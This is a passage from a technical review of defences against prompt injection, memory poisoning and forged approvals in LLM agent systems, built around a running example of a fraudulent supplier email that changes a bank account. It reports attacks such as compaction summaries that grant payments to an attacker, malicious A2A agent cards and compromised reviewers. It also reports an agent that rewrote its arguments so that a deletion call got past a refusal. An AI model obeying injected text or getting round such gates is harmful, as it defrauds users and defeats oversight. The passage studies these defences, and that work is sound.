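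The built-in label did better on average. On four benchmarks of injections in outside text, average attack success rates fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. The gains varied between models. On the third benchmark, the rate for Qwen3 8B fell from 47.0% to 8.1%, while the rate for Llama 2 7B barely changed, from 44.3% to 43.7%.

An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned vector to each embedding according to its source. On average, it did no better than written labels. Zverev and colleagues trained classifiers to tell instructions from data in the models' hidden states. With ISE, the classifiers were perfect in the earliest layers, but in later layers they did about as well as with written labels. With ASIDE, the distinction remained clearer throughout.

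The researchers also gave injected text the embeddings that an ASIDE model uses for instructions. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself provides protection. Each test was a single exchange, where it is clear which text is instruction and which is data. An agent's own notes and a peer's messages are harder to classify.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, went further and made the label affect how much the model uses a text. Their software assigns each token to one of four sources: the operator, the model itself, the user and other permitted content, or untrusted outside content. The model adds a learned signal for the source to the token's embedding. It also uses the source in attention, the step that determines how much one token draws on another. The attention score between tokens i and j becomes

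aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ).

The first part is the usual score, based on the tokens' content. The second part, B, depends only on their sources, rᵢ and rⱼ. At the start of training, B is strongly negative when the model's own tokens or the user's tokens attend to untrusted ones, and zero otherwise. If B is −5, for instance, the untrusted token's weight relative to the others falls to less than 1% of what it would have been.

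On Llama 3 8B without a defence, attacks succeeded 17% to 33% of the time on four test sets. Zhang and colleagues report that their method reduced these rates to near zero, while answers to ordinary requests stayed about as good as the original model's. They also report that the model withstood tailored attacks by people with full access to its weights, a much harder test than most earlier defences faced in their original papers. But these results come from the method's designers, and Nasr and colleagues' results are a good reason to wait for outsiders to test it.

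The training data also made the problem easier than it would be in an office. Zhang and colleagues inserted hostile instructions into otherwise permitted text and marked only those instructions as untrusted. Real software can identify an email as external, but not which sentence in it is hostile. The researchers suggest treating all external content as untrusted by default, but the model would then mostly ignore it. The clerk agent might miss a genuine change of bank account, or even the invoices it is supposed to report. If the office classified supplier emails as permitted content instead, the label would not protect against the fraudulent one.

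## Keeping track of origin through summaries and hand-overs

Suppose the office's software labels Monday's email as text from an unverified outsider. The clerk agent reads the email and writes its note, a new text with the clerk agent as its author. Even an accurate label on the email has no effect on Thursday unless the software copies it to the note.

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) traces such a loss in a scripted run. In the first session, an agent summarized an outside document into memory. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email because of it. When the memory store checked only signatures, it treated the summary as trusted, because the summary had a valid signature and no recorded link to the document, and the email went out. When the store also kept the link, the software blocked the email.

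### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is a set of software rules that pass labels from inputs to everything made from them. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the labels a mathematical order that determines where data may go. Biba's 1977 report, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, applied ordered levels to integrity, which is how far a system may rely on its data, so that anything made from low-integrity data is also low-integrity.

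The simplest version has two labels, with untrusted below trusted. If an item d is made from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, its label is the lowest of theirs:

L(d) = min(L(x₁), …, L(xₙ)).

In the accounts office, the email's label would reach the bank in four steps:

| Item | Made from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's email | Text from an outsider | Untrusted |
| The clerk agent's note | Operator's instructions (trusted), staff request (trusted), email (untrusted) | Untrusted |
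| The message that the account is verified | Instructions (trusted), Thursday's request (trusted), note (untrusted) | Untrusted |
| The account number in the transfer | Instructions (trusted), message (untrusted) | Untrusted |

If the clerk agent's context fills up before it writes the note, the summary also gets an untrusted label, and so does a note made from it. A tool gate that accepts only trusted account numbers would then block the transfer. The gate doesn't need to interpret the message or detect fraud, but it would also block a genuine change of account.

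The rule covers influence as well as copying. If the email had only led the clerk agent to leave a supplier off a list, the list would still be untrusted. But software cannot determine which sentences a model relied on, so it is safest to assume that everything in the context influenced everything the model wrote. Once the clerk agent has read one email, all its later output in that session is untrusted, including an invoice number it took from the office's own records.

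### Hiding untrusted text from the planning model

Two designs from 2025 avoid some of this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, a first model reads the user's request and writes a short program. When the program needs something from an email, a second model with no tools extracts it. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. An account number can still be traced to the email it came from, because the program stores it as a variable instead of folding it into a summary.

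Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL works less well when the next step depends on what the agent reads. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentDyn, a later benchmark of changing tasks, on which the tested versions of CaMeL completed none.

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model revise its plan as it goes. Its software labels tool results and can hide an untrusted one in a variable, so the planning model sees only the variable's name. The planning model can have a separate model answer a question about the hidden text in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and the policies can let that answer affect the plan. Like any typed channel, the fixed form stops commands but not false data. Costa and colleagues proved that untrusted data cannot influence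 protected decisions except through such answers, and reported that hiding tool results behind variables let agents complete more kinds of AgentDojo tasks securely.

CaMeL and FIDES follow data through one task. If the agent saves a value to memory without the label that records its origin, the next session has the value but not the label. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested a check in the style of CaMeL and FIDES that assumed memory was clean, and attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Jiang and colleagues rightly point out that this result applies only to that configuration. Neither design has to treat memory as trusted.

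### How three memory systems label derived entries

MemLineage, Louck's TMA-NM and PerMIT, three systems from 2026, keep labels in long-term memory. They differ mainly in how they label an entry that the agent made from other entries.

In MemLineage, each writer signs its entries with its own key, and the software adds them to a log that nobody can quietly edit. It also links each new entry to its parents, the entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. Distrust runs from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new entry c gets the highest level among its strongly linked parents p:

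level(c) = max level(p), over all p with w(p, c) > τ.

The weights are meant to keep the system from distrusting everything that shared a context with an email, but they can also cause it to lose the email's label. Suppose the model that estimates the weights gives the first link 0.9 and each later link 70% of the one before, so the weights are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold τ of 0.3, the label survives four rounds of summarizing and disappears in the fifth. By default, the system trusts an entry with no strong parent, so it would allow the fifth summary to justify a payment.

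An undeclared parent has the same effect. When Ouyang and Hou tested that case, the harmful action went through. They describe a strict setting that prevents this by refusing sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but it also blocks a legitimate instruction that the user stored directly.

TMA-NM has no weights. Its software records each text's origin on arrival, based on the channel it came through. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, however the agent rewrites it. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and everything passed into that call was trusted. This stops an attacker from gaining trust by having a reliable tool repeat false data. But the rule covers only the inputs to that call. If the clerk agent had already copied the new number into the supplier database, a later lookup could return it as trusted, so the gate must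 also treat database updates as sensitive actions.

PerMIT is the strictest, trusting only what the user types or explicitly confirms. All tool output starts as untrusted. The main model never reads untrusted memory and instead gets a handle, a reference to a hidden value. A second model without tools searches the memory and writes summaries, which stay untrusted. If the main model puts a handle in a tool call, the software displays the exact value and its source for approval. Approval creates a new trusted copy for use with that tool and leaves the original untrusted. In the accounts office, the person approving the payment would see the account number and the email it came from, instead of the clerk agent's statement that the account is verified.

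### What the proofs cover

MemLineage proves that an untrusted label survives along any chain of entries in which every link's weight is above the threshold. The proof is a simple induction, since each such link passes the label on. It does not show that the weights are accurate, which is more doubtful.

Louck used a model checker, a program that tries every sequence of steps, on a small version of TMA-NM with three memory slots and at most two sessions. In all 3,270 states the system could reach, no untrusted item led to a sensitive action without a valid approval. The checker also confirmed that no single step could break the safety condition. Louck argues by hand that this holds for a memory of any size. The proof assumes that the software always assigns each item the right origin, an assumption that fails if an attacker takes over a trusted channel.

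The proof checker Lean verified two properties of PerMIT for one user's memory and sessions of any length. First, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one the user typed or approved for that tool. Second, if two runs have the same user input, random choices, approval displays and approval decisions, the main model behaves identically in both, even if the hidden memory differs. An attacker can therefore influence the model only through what the approval screen shows and what the approver decides.

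Jiang and colleagues assume that the software labels text by source, never alters stored entries and displays them faithfully. The first property also requires that an approver who accepts a value intends to authorize it. A model or a tired employee acting as the approver can violate that assumption.

A correct proof also does not guarantee correct software. Jiang and colleagues found a gap between the two in a label-tracking defence supplied with Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants a memory that later makes the agent leak private data. When the agent searched its email, one component marked the session as untrusted, but the component that controlled outgoing email kept a separate record and never received the update. The defence should have prevented every leak, but agents running on the model GLM-5 leaked data in 4 of 40 runs.

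### Attacks and costs

All three systems reduced the measured attacks to zero:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| MemLineage, scripted attacks | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| MemLineage, live runs on GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| TMA-NM, poisoned entry used directly | 84% | 0% |
| TMA-NM, origin disguised | 68% | 0% |
| PerMIT, Kimi-K2.5 compared with an ordinary retrieval memory | 80% | 0% |

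Some of the zero success rates are more informative than others. MemLineage's scripted attacks show that the mechanism works as designed, but its live runs are too few to rule out a success rate of several percent. In TMA-NM's main test, the software knew the true origin of every item and refused every unapproved untrusted value, so a zero was almost guaranteed. Louck also wrote the tested versions of the rival defences.

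A better test of TMA-NM is whether it lets legitimate work through. It allowed every legitimate action that two independent trusted sources confirmed. Louck also ran it on top of Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, and kept the labels in a separate record. Attacks succeeded in none of 96 runs, compared with 50% without the defence, and 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through with or without it. In practice, it is harder to work out which memory a value in a tool call came from. One of Louck's supporting studies did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value.

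The benefit of PerMIT depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked nothing in Trojan Hippo even without a defence, so PerMIT could not improve its result. For the four main models, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time even when the approver accepted everything. Most of the protection for Kimi-K2.5 therefore came from other parts of the system, probably the separation between the two models, and approvals stopped the remaining attacks.

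The checks are fast. MemLineage takes about 0.2 milliseconds to write an entry and 0.7 to check eight retrieved ones, and TMA-NM takes about 0.001 milliseconds per decision. Approvals are a much bigger burden because they can block harmless requests. When PerMIT's main model also acted as approver, it rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests, and a small model in that role rejected up to 32%. With Kimi-K2.5, this reduced an overall usefulness score from 90 to 50.

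### Claims that spread between agents

Labels on whole messages work poorly for agents that send each other a mixture of facts, so Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) track individual claims in *From Spark to Fire*. They first planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and watched it spread in six frameworks for building agent teams. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with a reviewer.

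In their model, a small error grows at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ.

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts a claim from one colleague in a round, δ is the rate at which agents drop it again, and ρ(A) measures how densely messages connect the team. For five agents that all hear one another, ρ(A) is 4. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for this kind of network, so βρ(A) is 1.48, far above δ. If agents relied only on general suspicion to prevent the growth, they would have to adopt fewer than 1 in 100 of their colleagues' claims.

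Their defence is more selective. Software intercepts each message, splits it into claims and compares them with a lineage graph, a record of earlier claims, their sources and how they depend on one another. It passes claims that follow from confirmed ones and returns those that contradict them to the sender with the evidence. The rest are uncertain. Depending on the setting, the software forwards them with a warning, verifies only those from influential agents or verifies them all. It never uses an unverified claim to confirm another, so repeating an unverified claim doesn't make it more trusted.

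In the accounts office, the software could confirm that an invoice is due without accepting the account number in the same message. If that number differs from the one on record as confirmed, the software would send it back to the clerk agent, even if the change is genuine.

The defence kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs across its settings. Without it, an error presented as company policy reached the final result in 85% to 100% of runs on five frameworks and 32% to 52% on the sixth. But language models help verify the claims, so the graph can record a false claim as confirmed.

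### Permissions after compaction

Some tool gates work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. One of them, Progent, has a model turn the latest user message into a list of allowed tools and values. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that compaction can make text the user didn't write appear as the latest user message. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the software inserted the summary as a user message.

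In their main example, a user asks a banking agent what he spent in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then derives new permissions from the summary and allows one transfer to the attacker.

The researchers had changed Progent to derive permissions for each request instead of once per session, because with permissions fixed at the start, agents completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60. When a small model wrote the summaries, the new permissions named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 banking cases, but in none when the same kind of summary arrived as a tool result.

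Stronger models flagged the injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged false data. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number, and a notice stated a different one as plain data. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the account in the notice in 290 of 320 cases (91%). Using a stronger model to derive the permissions reduced this to 59%. Permissions derived from the user's own messages never allowed payment to that account.

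A better summary cannot fully solve this. Fei and colleagues prove that if a gate's only input is text, the rates at which it accepts genuine and forged records can differ by at most the statistical distance between the two kinds of record. That distance is zero for a perfect forgery, as with the two identical emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof.

Compaction can also lose a restriction. In 78 of 410 banking cases where the summary left out the attacker's account, the new permissions still allowed the transfer, mostly because they didn't limit who could receive money. Compaction can create a permission even when there is no attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report that a summary recorded the assistant's own plan as authorized by the user.

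Their remedy lets the agent read the summary but derives its permissions only from the user's original messages. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and keeps the exact text through compaction. Before deriving permissions, it checks that the messages are genuine, complete and in order, and if any check fails, it allows no tool calls. In 40 attacked sessions, this reduced completed attacks from 7 to 0 while the agent still read the summary. It added at most 0.4 milliseconds per request.

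Like CapLite, this protects the payments agent only if the software does not treat the clerk agent as the user. It also does not help when the user tells the agent to take a value from a document, as in "pay the account in the supplier's latest email".

### Memory reads that leave no record

Software can trace an action back to a memory only if it has recorded that the agent read that memory. A log of tool calls shows when an agent opens a notes file, but not when the software inserts notes automatically, as Claude Code does with its index file. In a system like MemLineage, a read that bypasses the normal retrieval step could leave an entry without a record of its parent, and the system would then trust that entry by default.

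A June 2026 study examined monitors that look for a memory read followed by an outgoing message. When agents could reach the poisoned text only through a tool, a logged read preceded the message in all 289 successful attacks that the researchers could check. This pattern disappeared when the software itself supplied the memory.

The researchers had recommended the pattern as a first filter, followed by a check of the recipient, but they withdrew that advice. Honest agents also look things up before they write to someone, and the monitor flagged 25% to 58% of harmless messages, depending on the model. If 1% of messages were attacks, there would be at least about 25 false alarms for every real one at the lowest of those rates, and about 57 at the highest. The recipient check did not help, because it flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside addresses. A log of memory reads helps trace where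 a bad value came from, but a read is poor evidence of an attack.

### When almost everything becomes untrusted

The lowest-label rule can leave an agent with very little that it may act on. Suppose an agent summarizes 20 texts, and each has an independent 10% chance of being untrusted. The summary keeps a trusted label only if all 20 texts are trusted, which happens about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the agent then combines five such summaries, the chance that the result is trusted is about 1 in 38,000.

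More summaries would stay trusted than this calculation suggests, because real inputs are not independent. An agent that works on internal accounts may see no outside text at all. But an agent whose job is to read email sees mostly outside text, so it would still spend nearly all its time in an untrusted state.

Trojan Hippo includes a defence that blocks all outgoing email once a session has read untrusted text. With GPT-5.4 and a retrieval memory, this defence lowered the average score over seven kinds of task from 99 to 67. The harmonic mean, which is zero if the agent fails completely at any one kind, fell from 99 to 0. The agent could still do much of its work, but not tasks that required reading something and then sending an email.

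Labels on individual values block fewer legitimate actions than labels on the whole context. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate actions in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted text. A rule that judged the whole context allowed none of them, while a rule that checked the source of each argument allowed 9 and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied. The second rule could allow a payment, for example, if the account number came from a trusted bill, even if the agent had also read an untrusted note.

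### Ways to restore trust

Since every step can only lower a label, a system needs a way to raise one again, and attackers will target it. The most obvious way is to ask a person. PerMIT shows the approver the exact value, but the approval remains valid for that value and tool, whatever the purpose, the date or the rest of the call. An employee who approves an account for a small refund has therefore also approved it for a large payment next month. TMA-NM ties each approval to one action, including the amount, and lets the agent use that approval only once. This prevents reuse but produces more requests, and people who approve dozens a day may stop reading them.

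TMA-NM also accepts confirmation from two independent trusted sources. In Louck's tests, attackers who controlled one source never succeeded, while those who controlled two succeeded in 67% of cases. Sources that depend on the same data aren't independent. When the software counted two such sources separately, attacks also succeeded 67% of the time, and when it counted them as one, no attacks succeeded. The office could phone the supplier and also ask its bank who owns the account, but the call would reach the fraudster if the employee took the phone number from Monday's email.

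Larger groups can share the work of checking. In PerMIT's shared memory, an entry becomes available without further approval once ten users or agents have endorsed it for the same use. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a poisoned entry has at most a 0.9% chance of passing per attempt, assuming that each honest reviewer catches it at least 60% of the time and that an attacker controls only two identities. In their simulations, the risk was higher when reviewers made the same mistakes, which is likely if they all run on the same model. In live tests, none of 12 poisoned entries reached the shared tier.

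Sometimes the software can avoid the decision by substituting a trusted value, as when MemLineage replaces an untrusted account number with one from a trusted bill and lets the payment continue. In six AgentDojo banking tests, agents completed five tasks with such replacements and four when the software simply refused. In the accounts office, a replacement would defeat the fraudster, because the money would go to the account already on file. But if the supplier really had changed banks, the payment would go to its old account, so the office would still have to phone.

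## Signatures and permission checks before an action

After an employee phones the supplier, the payments agent needs a way to confirm that the call took place. Any agent can write that an account is verified, and a label only records where that statement came from. A signed record of the call is harder to fake, and software can check it before the bank tool runs.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer's software combines a private key with the exact text to produce a short code, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the text. If a single digit of the text changes, the check fails. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. Suppose the clerk agent signs its message that the new account is verified:

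| What goes wrong | Does checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the account number on the way | Yes |
| An outsider writes a message in the clerk agent's name | Yes, unless the outsider has the key |
| Someone resends an old message | Only if the signed text includes a date or a single-use number |
| The clerk agent believed a fraudulent email | No |
| The clerk agent has no right to change a supplier's account | No |

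An outsider who can mislead the clerk agent doesn't need its key, because the clerk agent will sign the false message itself. Similarly, a signature on a memory entry shows which program wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not where the contents came from. So in Ouyang and Hou's scripted run, a correctly signed summary of an outsider's document could justify sending an email.

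### How A2A identifies agents

In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents from different makers, each agent's operator publishes an Agent Card. This file lists the agent's name, skills, network address and login requirements, and other agents use it to decide where to send work. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* includes a field for signatures on the card, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how they work. The publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed field order and spacing, and signs the result. The reader's software puts the card into the same form, fetches the public key identified in the signature, and uses it to check the signature.

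*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an unsigned agent card still conforms to the specification, even if it fails the recipient's own policy. If cards are unsigned, an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the network address. If a card is signed, the recipient still has to decide whether to trust the organization behind the key, which Ghumare treats as separate from checking the signature.

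A genuine card can also contain false or manipulative text. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two annotators classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction to make its own agent the top recommendation for cryptocurrency analysis, and a signature would only have confirmed who published it.

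Nine language models also screened the cards. GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the annotators, flagging 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also flagged 45.7% of the benign cards.

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) looks for attacks that remain possible when everyone follows the A2A specification and uses every optional safeguard, including signed cards. The researchers used language models to turn the specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, searched it for attacks, and confirmed 11 weaknesses. One is that nobody certifies the skills that operators claim for their own agents. A malicious agent can therefore advertise a skill it lacks, receive confidential data and return invented results without breaking any rule.

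Another weakness is that A2A establishes identity separately for each connection, so an agent in a chain knows who is calling it but not who started the task. Suppose a user's agent delegates to a second agent, which an attacker controls, and that agent delegates to a third. If the third needs a password for some service, its request travels back along the chain and seems to the user to come from their own agent. If the user sends the password back the same way, the attacker can keep a copy. The specification recommends sending such credentials by a separate route, but the service that issues them still gets no information about the chain.

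The protocol also lets agents keep a shared conversation history across tasks, but nobody owns that history. Any logged-in client that knows the history's identifier can start a task in it and receive answers based on another client's data. The client can also poison the shared memory by adding false statements that affect later tasks, even though every participant's identity is verified.

Lotfi and colleagues propose an owner for each history, certificates for skills from third parties, and a signed token that carries the originator's identity along the chain. In formal models of the three weaknesses these additions address, the attacks succeeded under the current rules and failed with the additions. The protocol's maintainers are working with the researchers to change the specification.

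### Communication, authorization and execution

Knowing who sent a message still leaves open who may approve a payment and who can make one. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, represent these as three separate structures:

- The communication graph records which agents can send messages to which others.
- The authorization hypergraph lists, for each protected action, every group of signers whose joint approval is sufficient. (An edge in a hypergraph can join any number of members, so one edge can represent a whole group.)
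- The execution graph records who can request each action, and whether the tool checks for approval before carrying it out.

In the accounts office, the clerk agent can send messages to the payments agent, and the payments agent can request transfers. These abilities do not give either agent the right to approve a new account.

The proof of approval is a set of signed statements, π. Let S(π) be the different people or programs that signed it, and let 𝒬ₓ be the list of sufficient groups for action x. The tool accepts the proof if

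π matches this exact action, π is recent enough, and Q ⊆ S(π) for some group Q in 𝒬ₓ.

The proof must match the object, the version of the record and the scope of the approval, so a proof for one supplier's account cannot release a payment to another. Repeated signatures from the same signer count as one.

The authority cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to produce a valid proof of a false claim:

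κ(x) = min |Q|, over all Q in 𝒬ₓ.

Suppose the office has three possible signers, A, B and C. If A alone can approve a new account, the only sufficient group is {A} and the cut is 1. If any two of the three must sign, the sufficient groups are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, and the cut is 2. The cut is also 2 if the office requires A and B specifically.

Rules with the same cut can still differ in risk. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of controlling each signer, the chance of a valid false proof is 10% with A alone, 1% with A and B, and 2.8% with any two of three. But the two-of-three rule lets the office approve genuine changes more often. If each signer is available 90% of the time, the office can approve a genuine change 97.2% of the time, compared with 81% when it needs both A and B.

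These calculations and the cut itself both require independent signers. Zhu and colleagues also assume that honest signers never sign unsupported false claims. A clerk agent that signs a false claim because it believed a fraudulent email breaks that assumption, even though no one stole its key. If the office made two agents its signers and both read the same email, one attacker could obtain both signatures with one message, so a cut of 2 would give little more protection than a cut of 1.

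### How models responded to routes and credentials

The researchers tested the three structures separately on artificial tasks, such as paying a $100 expense claim. Each task had two versions that looked identical to the acting agent, but a hidden record supported the claim that someone had approved the expense in only one of them. The agent could request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick, though not every experiment has usable results for all four.

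One experiment varied the route a message took through other agents but kept its final wording fixed. None of 27 comparisons over 120 tasks found a large effect, defined as at least 10 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The acting agent was not told the route, so the experiment does not show how models would react if they knew it.

A message's route mattered more when the agents along it could rewrite the message. Under one signing rule, GPT-5.4 carried out the action on false claims 33.3 percentage points less often with one route than with another. The difference was 16.7 points in the same direction for Claude, 6.7 points in the opposite direction for Llama, and zero for Nemotron. Ten of 27 comparisons met the criterion, but no single effect recurred across three models. A route can evidently influence an action by changing the message's content. That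 fits Abedini and colleagues' results, in which an agent's position in the network determined whose opinions it received.

Credentials had a stronger effect on some models. In a 24-task experiment with usable results for Claude and Nemotron, the claim came either unsigned or from an authenticated sender with delegated authority. When the claim was false, Claude requested the action 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more often with the authenticated sender, and Nemotron 33.3 to 37.5 points more often. Requests on true claims rose by similar amounts. The models saw the same text in both cases and could not have told true claims from false ones, so the result measures how much more readily they acted when a credential was present.

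That experiment combined the sender's identity with its authority. A later one, with 60 tasks, varied the information about the source without granting any authority. The table gives the percentage of false claims on which each model requested the action:

| Information with the claim | Claude | Nemotron | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Wording that suggests authority | 0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
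| Verified identity of the source | 0 | 0 | 98.3 |
| Outdated or out-of-scope credentials | 0 | 0 | 46.7 |
| Metadata that confers no authority | 0 | 83.3 | 95.0 |

Nemotron never acted when shown a verified identity, whether the claim was true or false, but it acted more often when shown irrelevant metadata. Outdated or out-of-scope credentials roughly halved Llama's requests, also regardless of whether the claim was true. Because Llama otherwise acted almost every time and Claude never did, the test could hardly show whether this information would make Llama more willing to act or Claude more careful. An office could not rely on Nemotron or Llama to interpret a credential correctly. Liao and colleagues found much the same problem in their source-marker audit.

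### What the tool gate stops

A tool gate can check a claim's proof without involving the model. In a 48-task experiment, each model received 240 false claims with invalid proofs. Nemotron requested the action in 52.1% of cases and Llama in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The gate blocked all of these requests.

That zero follows from the setup, because the gate is a fixed program that rejects every proof that fails its check, and this experiment counted only proofs that fail it. The result must be zero for any model, as long as the program works correctly and agents cannot reach the bank by another route. Under those conditions, the gate guarantees that no unauthorized payment goes through, but the request rates are a better guide to how the models behave.

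The request rates still matter in an office with a gate, because each refused request leaves a task unfinished. After the 257 refusals, the researchers gave the agents the correct record, and every agent chose a safe step. An agent that received only the refusal might have behaved differently.

Models also have less information than the gate. They can notice an old date in the text but cannot tell that a signature is mathematically invalid. Of ten proof defects the researchers tried, only reusing an old proof had a large effect in at least three models. It reduced requests by 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama.

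The gate cannot stop a false claim that enough compromised signers have approved. In a test with Llama, the tool never carried out the action when the attacker controlled fewer than the required number of signers, and always did when the attacker controlled enough. Llama was the only model to pass the pilot, which selected partly for the behavior under test, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about models in general.

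An earlier experiment recorded how often Claude and Nemotron requested the action on false claims as the number of compromised signers rose. The figures are percentages, and they count requests, which the tool might still refuse:

| Model and signing rule | Authority cut | No signer compromised | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, one signer | 1 | 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude, two named signers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
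| Claude, two of three | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron, one signer | 1 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Nemotron, two named signers | 2 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron, two of three | 2 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

Claude did not request the action until the attacker controlled enough signers for a valid proof. Nemotron often requested it when no valid proof could exist, so only the gate would have protected an office that used Nemotron.

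Claude's 3.3% under the two-of-three rule is weak evidence of useful protection against fraud, because Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims under that rule. The signing rule alone doesn't explain that low rate, since Llama completed every true task under the same rule in its own test. Zhu and colleagues do not establish why Claude acted on so few true claims. They also tried to test all three structures together, but the agents that forwarded messages failed the experiment's format checks, so the combined design remains untested.

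### A compromised reviewer

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) followed attacks through a complete pipeline. A supervisor program passes each task to a Researcher, which gathers information, then to a Validator, which reviews the task, and then to an Executor, which can change a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and Validator run on a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters. Of the 60 tasks, 36 are safe and 24 are unsafe.

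The Executor makes two checks. It requires a signed, single-use token for the specific task, and it separately consults a policy that lists the permitted actions. To measure what happens before those checks, the researchers define the Judgment Bypass Rate:

JBR = unsafe tasks under attack in which the Validator's real review was bypassed ÷ all unsafe tasks under attack.

The attack labeled memory poisoning actually replaces the Validator with a routine that forges approvals and never calls the model, so the JBR is 100% by construction. Every unsafe action went through without the Executor's checks, but none did when the checks were in place, even though the Validator was just as compromised.

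The researchers then tested each check alone against an attacker who had the signing key. The token gave no protection, because the attacker could sign a valid one for any task. The policy stopped every unsafe action. Tokens should still help against attackers without the key, but the researchers did not test that.

The policy's perfect score needs the same caution as the gate's zero, because the researchers copied the policy from the labels they used to grade the tasks. A second policy, written by hand without access to the labels, also stopped everything. But the same group wrote both policies and the tasks, so the matching results don't show that another organization would write an equally good policy.

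A second attack put a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. The forgery never led the Validator to approve an unsafe task, but it did lead the Validator to block 49.1% of the safe tasks when the Executor's checks were switched on. An attacker could therefore have stopped legitimate work without getting an unsafe task approved.

Adding an Observer reduced that figure to 7.4%. The Observer is another call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the text. The JBR rose from 0% to 4.2%, apparently because the Validator now judged tasks on their merits and sometimes got them wrong. The policy stopped those errors. The forged approvals were conspicuous, so subtler ones might get past the Observer more often.

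A policy that lists only permitted actions would not protect the supplier, because the payments agent must be allowed to make payments. The check also has to cover the account number.

### Checking where an argument came from

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks both who authorized a call and where its data came from. An approval applies to one session and one exact set of arguments, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. If an argument such as an account number changes, the agent needs a new approval. Approvals must come from the operator's settings or from the software that displays approval requests, so text in memory cannot create one.

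In one test, a memory file contained a false claim that the user had given standing approval for refunds. AGATE refused the refund for lack of authority because no tools had been approved in advance. If the operator had approved the refund tool in general, the authority check would have let the call through, and only the check on the data could have stopped it. Across 12 business scenarios, AGATE refused 11 requests for lack of authority with no tools approved and 5 with 22 approved. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much legitimate work agents could complete with no tools approved.

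AGATE checks the data by recording fragments of the text an agent reads and looking for them in outgoing calls. This can fail when the agent rewrites a value. In a mailbox-cleaning task, another forged approval led an agent to ask to permanently delete messages. AGATE refused the call because of where its data came from, but the agent changed the arguments and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool.

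The same method interferes with ordinary work, which often consists of copying text. AGATE refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight refusals, five involved legitimate reuse of text, two were false matches on file names, and one correctly applied the rule. Some agents may have completed their tasks anyway, so 6 of 11 is not a task failure rate. The researchers removed four other false refusals by no longer scanning the descriptions that agents attach to commands.

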